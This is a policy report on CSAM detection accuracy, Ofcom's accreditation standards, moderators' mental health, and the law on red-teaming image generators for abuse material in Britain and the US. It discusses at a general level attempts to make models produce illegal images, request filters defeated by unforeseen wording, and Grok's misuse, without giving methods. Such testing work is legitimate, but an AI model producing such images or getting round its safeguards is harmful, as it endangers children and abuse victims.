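| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored or account actions reversed, as a share of items acted on |
| Microsoft | not given | not given | Too little data to calculate a rate |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

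Google's figures are for matching known images, while Yubo's are for the much harder job of detecting new material and grooming. Comparing them directly could easily make Yubo's software seem dozens of times worse than Google's. The companies also calculated their figures in different ways. They did not use the Commission's standard form, which they said became available only towards the end of the reporting period.

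Google's calculation is the easiest to interpret. Reviewers confirmed all but 10 of 1,834 flagged items in 2024, so precision was about 99.5%. Precision is a different measure from the false positive rate. The classifier in the example has a false positive rate of 0.1%, but its error rate by Google's method would be 99.1%, because almost all of its flags are wrong. Anyone comparing two products needs to know which measure each seller means by "error rate".

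In 2023 Meta acted on about 3.6 million items, users appealed about 254,500 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 11,600. It divided the reversals by all 3.6 million items to get an error rate of 0.32%, which in effect counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct. But Meta reversed 4.6% of the decisions that users did appeal. If the same share of the others had been wrong, Meta would have made about 164,000 mistakes instead of 11,600. The true number is probably between the two, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some of them may have been too ashamed or frightened to contest an accusation of this kind.

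Misses also don't show up in appeals. A person whose abuse images got through has no reason to complain, and the child in them usually doesn't know they got through. The only errors the regulation required companies to report were false positives, and none of the five companies' figures covers misses. A company could therefore have improved its figure by raising its threshold, which would let more abuse images through.

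Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, sees the report as an admission of failure. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he argues that the Commission failed to collect usable data, could not link scanning to convictions, and found "significant error rates". He objects to making the regulation permanent on this basis. His criticism of the data is fair, and the Commission acknowledges that the companies' figures are not necessarily comparable. His claim about error rates is true of Yubo's figures but not of Google's, which show that nearly all its hash matches were right. The data is too weak to show either that scanning in general is inaccurate or that it works.

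### Ofcom's accuracy standards

Common tests would make such figures comparable, and Ofcom has considered requiring them. It can order a platform to use accredited software against child abuse material or publicly shared terrorist content, and that software must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* of December 2024 proposed two ways to set those standards. Ofcom could examine the developer's evidence, which it called an audit-based assessment, or do that and then test the software independently.

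Independent testing would have taken a lot of work. Ofcom would have needed real illegal material, probably through special agreements with police, and a large amount of harmless material. It would have had to keep the collection secret from developers, check its labels and update it regularly. It could then have measured false positives, misses and several other quantities for every product on the same data.

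In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to rely on the audit alone. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that independent testing would cost Ofcom and developers money, and that the expense and complexity might put developers off applying. Accreditation is voluntary, and if no product is accredited, Ofcom can't order anyone to use one. Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* describes leaving out independent testing as one way to keep the standards "no higher than is necessary". The government published its standards on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

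In Ofcom's audit, the assessors examine documents instead of a sample of the software's decisions. Under Ofcom's draft, they give each answer 0, 1 or 5 points, depending on how complete the evidence is. The points for each objective are converted into a score out of 100. A product needs at least 80 for its performance results, at least 40 for every other objective, such as the quality of its test data, and at least 60 overall.

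The draft sets no maximum for any error rate. Developers have to report the false positive rate, but Ofcom's sample questions list the miss rate only among other relevant measures. The sample questions on overall results and difficult cases require independent checks for full marks. A developer with only internal results could therefore get at most 17 of the 25 performance points, a score of 68, below the required 80. Ofcom calls these questions illustrative, so the real ones may differ.

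Another part of the draft covers material that developers must not see. Products should be compared with expert human judgment "where possible". A developer who had no access to the data can explain why no comparison exists, and if the assessors accept the explanation, they leave that objective out of the score. This is fair to developers, who can't be expected to break the law. But a product can then be accredited without anyone comparing its decisions with an expert's.

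Several respondents to the consultation wanted firmer tests. The National Crime Agency asked for test collections with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal items. It thought using the same real abuse images for every product could help build trust, but asked who could lawfully supply and store them. Videntifier, which makes matching software, suggested a standard test database. X wanted continuous evaluation, including on its own service. Another respondent pointed out that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion might label other forms of abuse as harmless, so tests must account for what each product is meant to find.

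The main objection was the cost to developers, raised by Google, Cyacomb (a software company) and the NSPCC (a child protection charity), among others. Some respondents thought the process could be too much for small firms. Google also warned that giving outside assessors details of its detection methods would increase the risk of those details reaching people who wanted to avoid detection.

Ofcom replied that a compulsory test database would not solve the problem, because Ofcom could not easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly. This is a good argument against letting developers test themselves on a common database, but it is also one of the best arguments for independent testing, which Ofcom had decided against. Ofcom's concern about deterring applicants is more persuasive. Ofcom accepts that suitable technology may not exist yet and knows of no other regulator that has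 tried to accredit such tools.

Independent testing could still happen later, because Ofcom will consider whether to have an accredited product tested for compatibility with a platform before ordering the platform to use it. Ofcom argues that this is the right time to examine performance on a particular platform, because nobody knows at accreditation where the software will run. A test on the platform's own traffic could also include a sampling audit, if Ofcom found people who were allowed to view the results.

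## What looking costs the people who do it

A sampling audit needs people who are both permitted and willing to look at the material. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) observe in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that reviewing such material seems an obvious job to automate, because disturbing pictures can't harm an algorithm. Some people therefore treat the harm to reviewers as a reason to remove them, while others think employers can reduce the harm enough for human review to remain the standard. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) lean towards the second view in *I've Seen Enough*. They expect people to remain essential to these judgments and argue that working conditions often affect the risk more than the amount of material a person sees.

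### How common the harm is

Most of the evidence comes from *content moderators*, who review posts for online services. Many of them see child abuse images, but usually alongside violence, pornography and hate speech. Since 2013, the American manual of mental disorders has listed repeated exposure to such material at work as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD have unwanted memories of what they saw, avoid reminders of it and often become anxious or low.

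Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. By questionnaire, 25.9% had probable PTSD and 48.5% had probable depression. The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in these two smaller groups:

| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
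|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |

Five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers did rate the moderators' symptoms as worse than the comparison group's, though still mild on average. The often-repeated figure of about a quarter is therefore better evidence of how many moderators have troubling symptoms than of how many have PTSD.

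Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three of the 45 participants had one. If those cases had fallen at random, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. The difference in past depression is larger, but nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been depressed already.

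Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed a more complete sample, 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one entertainment company. This makes it unlikely that only the most distressed people replied. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study that used the same questionnaire. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored more than four points higher on a 40-point scale than those who saw it less often.

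Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day people spent on distressing material. The two results are compatible. Most people in Gauthier's study spent two to four hours a day on it, probably because their employers set limits, so the researchers could not compare light and heavy exposure. Someone who sees such material once a month may well be safer than someone who sees it daily, even if cutting a daily shift from four hours to three makes little difference. This difference between occasional and daily exposure matters for audits, where a reviewer might see only a few prohibited items in months.

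The figures for police are similar. Woodhams and Duran (2024), in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, cite research in which 25% of staff on American child exploitation task forces reported high levels of *secondary traumatic stress*, PTSD-like symptoms that come from other people's trauma. These staff may also meet victims and suspects, so the pictures are not the only possible cause. Police also have a reason to keep looking that most moderators lack. According to *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, a successful investigation can stop ongoing abuse and save a child's life.

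AI has created another group at risk. Unlike moderators, red teamers have to imagine harmful material and invent ways of getting a model to produce it, as well as read it. They then record how harmful it was and start again, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes.

### Limits, rotation and counselling

Many employers already limit how long people spend on disturbing material. The American moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study averaged 4.7 hours a day and the international ones 3.0. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating people between types of content and requiring breaks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest moving people to other work for weeks or months when they show signs of strain, and asking moderators to rate their distress during a shift without letting the employer see the answers. These are reasonable ideas, but neither study tested them.

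Counselling has a mixed record. At the entertainment company, people who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard. Comparing users with non-users could understate the service's benefits, since people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed, although the distress could also have caused the worry. An earlier survey, *Content moderator coping strategies*, found that support from colleagues was associated with lower distress, but use of wellbeing services was not. Reviewers who are not allowed to describe their work to anyone outside a secure room could find support from colleagues hard to get.

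The longest study of a support programme comes from TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that runs the programme and offers its moderators resilience training during paid working hours. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of them. Among the 131 who completed all three surveys, secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a change that could be due to chance. Burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0, which was statistically significant.

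Savio and colleagues suggest that the training probably helped keep trauma symptoms stable, but their study had no control group because they thought it would be wrong to deny anyone support. TaskUs also screens applicants for resilience. The study ran for 18 months, but people's first and last surveys were on average only about 11 months apart. The 180 people without a third survey had started with slightly higher traumatic stress scores, about 21.8 on average. Some had joined too late to complete it and others may have resigned, but the researchers don't know how many. Comparing two programmes would be a better test and still give everyone support.

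Some common advice does not seem to work. Several websites tell people who view traumatic pictures to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (2026) reports an experiment in which 202 people did a simulated moderation task, and imagining the glass did not reduce the harm.

### Showing less of the picture

Another way to protect reviewers is to show them less. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do AI content work, lists methods that researchers have explored, including a smaller visible area, greyscale, hidden faces, muted sound and control over video speed. Reviewers can often recognise a prohibited picture from very little detail, but they may need the hidden detail to judge a doubtful one.

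Das and colleagues tested six ways of showing images to online workers. Each worker classified nine images as sexual, violent or safe. Some saw the originals and some saw images with a fixed blur. Others saw a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, or remove from a small area by clicking on it or hovering over it.

| Display | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Would feel "emotionally drained" by this work |
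|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | −26.9 | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 | 51% |
| Hold the pointer to reveal | +0.4 | 18% |

Fixed blur made people less accurate, while blur they could lift had no significant effect on accuracy or speed. Das and colleagues recommend the pointer design, which also produced the lowest overall exhaustion scores. The clicking design produced the highest, perhaps because it needed so many clicks. But the differences in comfort and in the balance of good and bad feelings were not statistically significant, and nine images are too few to show how a person would feel after a year. The researchers had also removed ambiguous images, which a professional is most likely to need to see in full.

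In an earlier trial, by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan in 2019, working moderators at Google reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and greyscale or blurred images for another two. Greyscale increased positive feelings among 76 moderators and still let them flag the most extreme images. Blur irritated the 37 who tried it and reduced their positive feelings. Neither change reduced negative feelings. The moderators knew the new display was meant to help them, which may have raised their scores.

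Psychologists have since tested fixed blur and greyscale in two larger experiments on a simulated moderation task. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 people to blurred, greyscale or normal pictures. The three groups did not differ significantly in mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories afterwards. In the second, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose normal pictures, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale tended to believe it had reduced the impact, but their mood and anxiety were no better than the others'. One possible explanation is that people imagined the missing details.

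All the groups in these two experiments judged the clearest violations about equally well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. Neither experiment tested a blur that people could remove from one part of a picture, so the design Das and colleagues preferred could still help.

Other filters are meant to keep the outlines while making the scene look less real. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), Sarridis and colleagues found that making pictures look like drawings significantly reduced negative emotions and left the content recognisable. For video, a cartoon effect seemed to work better than blur or greyscale, according to the review of earlier trials in *HateBuffer* (2025). Professionals told Sarridis and colleagues that they still had to inspect every detail of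 the original. They suggested viewing the filtered version first as preparation, which might reduce the shock, although reviewers would still see the original.

### When AI takes the clear cases

AI can reduce the total amount of disturbing material that people see and still make each remaining reviewer's day worse. Suppose that ten reviewers share 5,000 items a day, of which 500 are disturbing. A company then introduces a classifier that decides 4,000 of them, including half of the disturbing ones:

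| | Items per reviewer | Disturbing items per reviewer | Disturbing items seen by all reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, ten reviewers | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| After, ten reviewers | 100 | 25 | 250 |
| After, two reviewers | 500 | 125 | 250 |

The same software halves each person's exposure to disturbing items if the company keeps all ten reviewers, but multiplies it by two and a half if the company keeps only two and expects them to work at the same pace. In both cases, disturbing items rise from a tenth of the work to a quarter, because most of the harmless pictures that used to give reviewers a rest are gone. The remaining items are also harder to decide, so people may have to look at them for longer.

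How much software protects reviewers depends on which cases it removes. Hash matching removes repeats of known abuse images, so it spares reviewers some of the worst material. A more precise classifier may protect them much less. OpenAI's new classifier, for example, should find about as many abusive images as the old one from roughly half as many flags. Staff who open every flag would save a good deal of time, but nearly all the images they avoided would not have shown abuse.

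Companies' figures don't show whether AI filtering has made reviewers better off. *HateBuffer* notes that, according to X's transparency report for 2024, human moderators were needed for 99.75% of the more than two million hate speech posts X removed. Hate speech depends heavily on context, so the share for abuse images could be far lower. Spence and DeMarco think AI filtering has done little to reduce exposure because moderators still have to review what it flags. But neither they nor Gauthier and colleagues followed moderators through the introduction of such a system. To find out whether it helps, a company would have to measure moderators' symptoms and record how many disturbing items each one sees, and for how long, before and after introducing it.

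Automation also needs labelled examples, so some of the viewing may move to another workforce. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, reports that workers in low-paid regions such as East Africa, India and the Philippines do most data labelling. Many say they get no psychological support, face targets that are hard or impossible to meet, and lose pay when they fall short.

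### Claims, settlements and lost jobs

Moderators have won some of their claims. In 2018 a former moderator sued Facebook in California, saying that violent images had caused PTSD. The company settled in 2020, agreeing to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 current and former moderators, an average of about $5,000 each before legal costs. In 2024 a Spanish court ruled that work had caused a Facebook moderator's mental illness. The ruling concerns only one person, but it is stronger evidence of harm than the settlement, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid a trial.

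In January 2025, contractors who helped train AI models sued the data company Scale AI in California over psychological harm. In Kenya, 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and its contractor Samasource for trauma and exploitation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November, moderators in Nairobi were still putting pressure on Meta, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

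Workers who complain about this job do not necessarily want to lose it. Telus dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. In September 2026 a small union asked a court to cancel the redundancies (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). More than half of the workers had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and the union called the dismissals retaliation. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes another grievance, that moderators spent years viewing the worst material to train AI without being told what the work was for.

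Replacing these workers prevents further exposure but does not treat symptoms they already have, and they may lose their employer's counselling along with their pay. Moderation is also not always worse than the jobs they would otherwise do. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved since the move. This may be partly because the company had designed a wellbeing service specifically for its moderators.

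## Who may lawfully look, and whether more people should be allowed to

Good pay and counselling can make it safer for staff to review abuse images, but they don't make it legal. A company testing whether its image generator can produce CSAM has a further difficulty, because if it can, the test will create an illegal image. Testers therefore face "significant legal jeopardy", the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Britain has decided to license a few testers, while the United States has so far left them exposed to prosecution.

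### Testing under American law

American federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess CSAM, with no general exemption for safety tests. The law covers computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child, as well as altered pictures of identifiable children. A separate law covers obscene images of children who don't exist. Someone who possesses fewer than three abuse images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. The defence helps someone who comes across an image by accident, but it doesn't cover producing one.

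Online companies that learn of apparent CSAM on their services must also report it to NCMEC and preserve the material for a year. Before the REPORT Act of 2024 the period was 90 days, which was often too short for the police. A company may keep the material for longer to help reduce child exploitation, but the law has no explicit provision for using it to train or test a classifier. A company whose test produced an illegal image might also have to report its own staff.

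Some states have tried to protect testers. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM. But Mithani (2025) points out in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. A company relying on the Arkansas exemption could still face the stricter federal charges.

A federal appeals court has since made the law on possession less certain. In the Seventh Circuit case *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accuse a man of using Stable Diffusion to make realistic abuse images of children. The trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that people may keep obscene material at home. As Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, the appeals court agreed in August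 that the Constitution protects such possession, as long as the images depict no real person and never leave the house. The court also invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

The ruling is little help to a company, because it applies to homes rather than offices and the trial judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand. A tester also can't be sure in advance that a generator's output won't resemble a real child.

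Companies can face legal risk for releasing a model as well as for testing it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, January 2026) applies German law to a series of scenarios and concludes that when a user generates abuse images, the people responsible for the model may be criminally liable too, including independent developers and researchers. Liability can depend on the type of image, the model's intended purpose and how the provider moderates content. A careful provider would therefore want to know what its model can produce. German law excuses possession that serves only to carry out official or professional duties, but testing one's own product would not obviously qualify.

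### Proposals for a federal safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, is the best-known advocate of a safe harbour for testing AI models. She told Mithani that testers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the offenders they imitate have no such limits. She wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that would let companies test their models for CSAM.

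The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for security researchers, who had risked prosecution for hacking when they looked for flaws in other people's software. The president could also issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

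The proposal got more attention in January 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create non-consensual sexual images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the EU and Ofcom opened investigations, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings on a safe harbour. In an article quoted by Newser, she noted that the government had protected security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and warned against "years of government inaction again".

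Congress has not passed a safe harbour, and the related bills mostly deal with other problems. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Safe Cloud Storage Act and sent it to the House. It would protect approved cloud companies from liability for storing CSAM on behalf of the police, as BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) summarises it. A bill from Senators Cornyn and Kim on abuse images in AI training data would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*.

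Other proposals would put more pressure on companies. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, would require independent child-safety audits of certain AI systems. Unless some law protected the auditors, they, like a generator's maker, could not lawfully ask it for an illegal image. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host abuse images. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reports that the act's sponsors offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

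Pfefferkorn has found that some politicians see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. Congress could meet this objection by protecting only the test. A company that found a serious weakness and released the model anyway would be as liable as before, and the test records would be evidence that it knew about the weakness.

### The British testing defence

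Under English law, a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an abuse image but not to making one. A separate defence covers making images to prevent or investigate crime. The government evidently thought that defence too uncertain for product tests. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test what an AI model can produce.

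The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers create a new defence for people they authorise. It can cover two kinds of work: testing whether a technology could be used to create prohibited material, and investigating whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. An early version of the bill covered only tests for CSAM. The government widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and text such as advice on grooming. The Act lists the offences to which the defence can apply, and in England and Wales they include:

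| Subject | Offences the defence can cover |
|---|---|
| Children | Making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs, including AI-generated ones; possessing other prohibited images, image generators made for abuse, or guides to abuse |
| Adults | Sharing intimate images; creating or requesting fake ones; possessing extreme pornography |
| Either | Publishing obscene material; sending indecent messages over a public network |

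Similar lists apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. One new offence on the list forbids making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's official text of the Act shows that the offence is not yet in force.

Ministers have been able to make regulations for the defence since 29 June. They don't appear to have made any by early December, so no tester can rely on it yet. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve any regulations. Ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees to recover their costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence, punishable only with a fine.

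The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the Act leaves so much to regulations because the technology changes quickly, and ministers want to be able to authorise a new tester or revise the conditions without waiting for another Act. It also mentions the risk that an authorised tester might substantially fail to follow the safety conditions.

AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become testers. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government promised to bring in experts to help design the safeguards. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is helping with this work and expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

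The defence covers tests of technology that might *create* prohibited material, so it doesn't seem to help developers who need real abuse images to test a classifier that screens users' uploads. They would still need police or another authorised body to run the tests.

Regulations will also have to settle whether testers may keep what they generate. The earlier clause expressly allowed for keeping information from tests, but the final Act doesn't mention it. Developers who had to delete every illegal image immediately couldn't use those images to check that a fix had worked, but letting them keep the images would leave each company with a collection that someone might steal.

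### What direct tests would add

Supporters of direct testing say developers can't otherwise tell whether their safeguards work. A filter on users' requests may seem to work until someone words a request in a way its makers didn't expect. OpenAI and several child-safety groups want the law to allow more testing. According to the IWF (2025), testers now risk committing an offence if they accidentally produce an illegal image.

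The case is strongest for models that companies keep on their own servers, where they can fix a weakness for every user at once. Testing a model that anyone can download is less useful, because offenders can retrain it on their own computers. AISI accepts that checks before release can't prevent this and wants further safeguards in how people distribute and use models.

Permission to test won't help if a company doesn't want to find the problem. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about changing the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the British charity NSPCC thinks tests should be compulsory, whereas the Act only permits them. A government could hardly require tests before it had authorised enough testers,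 but a voluntary scheme will probably attract the companies that already take the most care.

### New images and the people in them

A direct test can add to the very material that child-safety groups want to remove. How much it adds depends on how often the safeguards fail. Suppose that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get an illegal image from a model:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Illegal images expected | Chance that none succeeds |
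|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% |

A test of a safe model would therefore create few illegal images or none. Testers who stopped at the first illegal image would still show that the safeguards can fail, but they would learn less about how often or why, so a developer trying to repair the model might ask for more tests. Regulators could require testers to stop at the first image in checks before release and require a separate permission for repair work.

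The objection is more serious when a model depicts real people. According to the UK government, the IWF found a web page with links to AI models adapted to depict 128 named victims of abuse. Running one of these models could create new abuse images of someone who has already been abused. The British definition of testing includes investigating such models, so ministers could authorise it. They would do better to require testers to use methods that produce no picture, such as Gaussian probing, wherever these work. But researchers have tested those methods only on add-ons, so the methods don't yet help a company preparing to release a new generator.

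Victims may also benefit from tests that stop a popular product from producing images of them. The IWF's chief executive welcomed the British plan, saying that AI tools let criminals victimise survivors again "with just a few clicks". The IWF has long experience of removing these images, but it may become an authorised tester itself. Some survivors may object to anyone creating more images, even for testing. The government's announcement promised a group of experts in AI and child safety but didn't mention survivors. Survivors should have a say in the conditions for testing, especially for models that depict real victims.

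### Leaks, impostors and oversight

If more organisations are allowed to test, images could also leak from more places. Testers could reduce this risk by working on offline computers and deleting images on a fixed schedule. A classifier could sort the output first so that staff opened only the doubtful images, although nobody would then notice what the classifier missed. Large AI companies will be able to afford these precautions more easily than a charity or a university.

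Some people fear that offenders would pose as safety staff to generate CSAM legally. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that Congress could prevent this by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude a stranger who, after the police found illegal images, claimed to be doing research. It would do less to stop an offender who took a job as a tester, so companies would also need to run background checks, record every attempt, and have someone other than the tester review the record.

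The same limit would exclude most independent researchers, including academics like those at MIT who developed Gaussian probing. They could test a company's model only under contract, which might give the company some control over what they published. The British system can avoid this, because ministers may authorise a university or charity directly. But the government would then decide which applicants are trustworthy.

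Oversight of the testers is still the weakest part of the British plan. Parliament will vote on the general regulations but not on individual authorisations or their conditions, which the UK government describes as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". A fine may not worry a large company much, but losing its authorisation might. Someone who used an authorisation to disguise abuse would presumably still face the ordinary offences, since the defence applies only to testing. That safeguard depends on inspectors being able to tell testing from abuse, and ministers have not yet said who will inspect.

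### What companies do meanwhile

Companies can already test lawfully for some of the abilities that would allow a model to produce CSAM, such as whether it can draw a child and whether it can draw a nude adult. But general image generators can usually draw children, and these tests don't show whether the safeguards would stop someone from combining the two abilities. A company can also test its filter for users' requests without connecting the filter to the generator. This shows which requests the filter blocks, but not what the generator would have produced from the others.

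Thorn has partners that may lawfully hold CSAM and can run its software on real material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that relying on these partners slows the work, because his team has to wait for them to explain why a model performs badly. He said Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn hesitates even though few organisations have more experience of child safety or better reasons to test.

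Companies say little publicly about their own tests, perhaps because they fear legal trouble. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team its models for child sexual exploitation, but did not say how. Anthropic may face less legal risk than the maker of an image generator, because its Claude models mainly produce text and the federal laws on CSAM cover only visual material. Meta, Microsoft and CivitAI committed in 2024 to follow Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, but federal law may prevent them from completing such tests.

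In the meantime, AISI and Thorn have published a protocol that companies can follow without special permission. It recommends ways for model developers and the sites that host models to make the models harder to misuse. It lists detecting CSAM in training data and in a model's output as unsolved problems.

### When American law rewards looking

The law on creating and possessing CSAM gives companies good reason to keep their staff away from it. But when a user uploads an abuse image, American search law can give the company a reason to have someone open the file, because the police may then find it easier to act.

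Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police generally need a warrant to search someone's private files. The rule doesn't bind a private company acting on its own initiative. If the company has already searched a file, police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. When the company's software has matched a file to a known abuse image but no employee has opened it, courts disagree about whether an officer who opens the file is repeating the company's search or going beyond it.

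Four appeals courts have answered as follows:

| Case | Court | Did the police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes |
| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes, but prosecutors could use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith |

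In *Reddick*, the court thought the officer had only confirmed what the match already showed. The court in *Miller* reasoned that a reliable match makes it virtually certain what a file contains, so opening it reveals nothing important that the company's search had not. In *Wilson*, the court replied that the police knew from the match only that Google's software had recognised the images. An officer learned exactly what they showed by opening them. Google employees had seen matching images before, but nobody at Google had opened the files Wilson sent.

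*Wilson* seems right that looking at a picture reveals more than a report of a match. *Miller* has a practical point, since a good match to a well-checked list is very unlikely to be wrong. But that argument depends on the software and threshold, as Amazon's false matches show.

The argument for opening a file without a warrant is weaker still when a classifier has flagged material that nobody has judged before. As companies rely more on classifiers, they will send the police more such files.

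Whether a company employee viewed a file matters to NCMEC as well as the police. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government, or at least its agent, under search law. NCMEC asks companies on its reporting form whether they viewed each file, partly because the answer affects what investigators may do next. If no employee looked, the police can still apply for a warrant based on a match, so the case can continue. But each application takes time, and the child in a new image may still be in danger.

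A company can avoid the delay by having an employee open every flagged file, but this harms the employee. Federal law requires companies to minimise the number of employees with access to reported images, so the few who have access may see a great many. Congress can't easily solve the problem by ordering companies to look, because courts might then treat their staff as government agents who need a warrant. This is one reason federal law requires companies to report the CSAM they find but not to search for it.

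### Biology and weapons

The law gives people much more discretion over hazardous biology. Reading or writing a dangerous answer about a virus is seldom a crime in itself, so a company can remove a chatbot's safeguards and ask it dangerous questions. Several tests of dangerous biological knowledge depend on this freedom. Governments restrict some technical information through export rules, and showing it to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if it never leaves the country. Access to nuclear secrets, however, requires clearance, and disclosing them can be a serious crime.

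Otherwise, the limits are mainly voluntary, such as keeping test questions private or not asking for the most dangerous details. This lets developers find and fix weaknesses before release, but it depends on their judgment and security. Biology is an imperfect guide to CSAM, because a generated abuse image may harm the person it resembles even if only one tester sees it. Still, biology shows that companies will run demanding tests of dangerous abilities when the law allows it.

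### What the first authorised tests could settle

The dispute depends on evidence that nobody has yet, and Britain will probably produce some of it first. In a useful trial, one team would test models using only the indirect methods that are lawful now, while authorised testers tried to produce prohibited images with the same models. The case for permission would be strong if the authorised testers kept finding serious weaknesses that the other team had missed, and developers could fix them. If the indirect methods found nearly all the same weaknesses, there would be little reason to create illegal images.

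Ministers would also need to publish the number of images that testers created and deleted, any leaks or broken conditions, and any case in which someone used an authorisation as cover. A year without a reported incident would mean little if nobody had inspected the testers. Even one leak would be a strong reason to tighten the rules, though whether to end the scheme would depend on what the tests had prevented. Other governments could use this record to decide whether to follow Britain, without anyone outside the scheme having to see an image.
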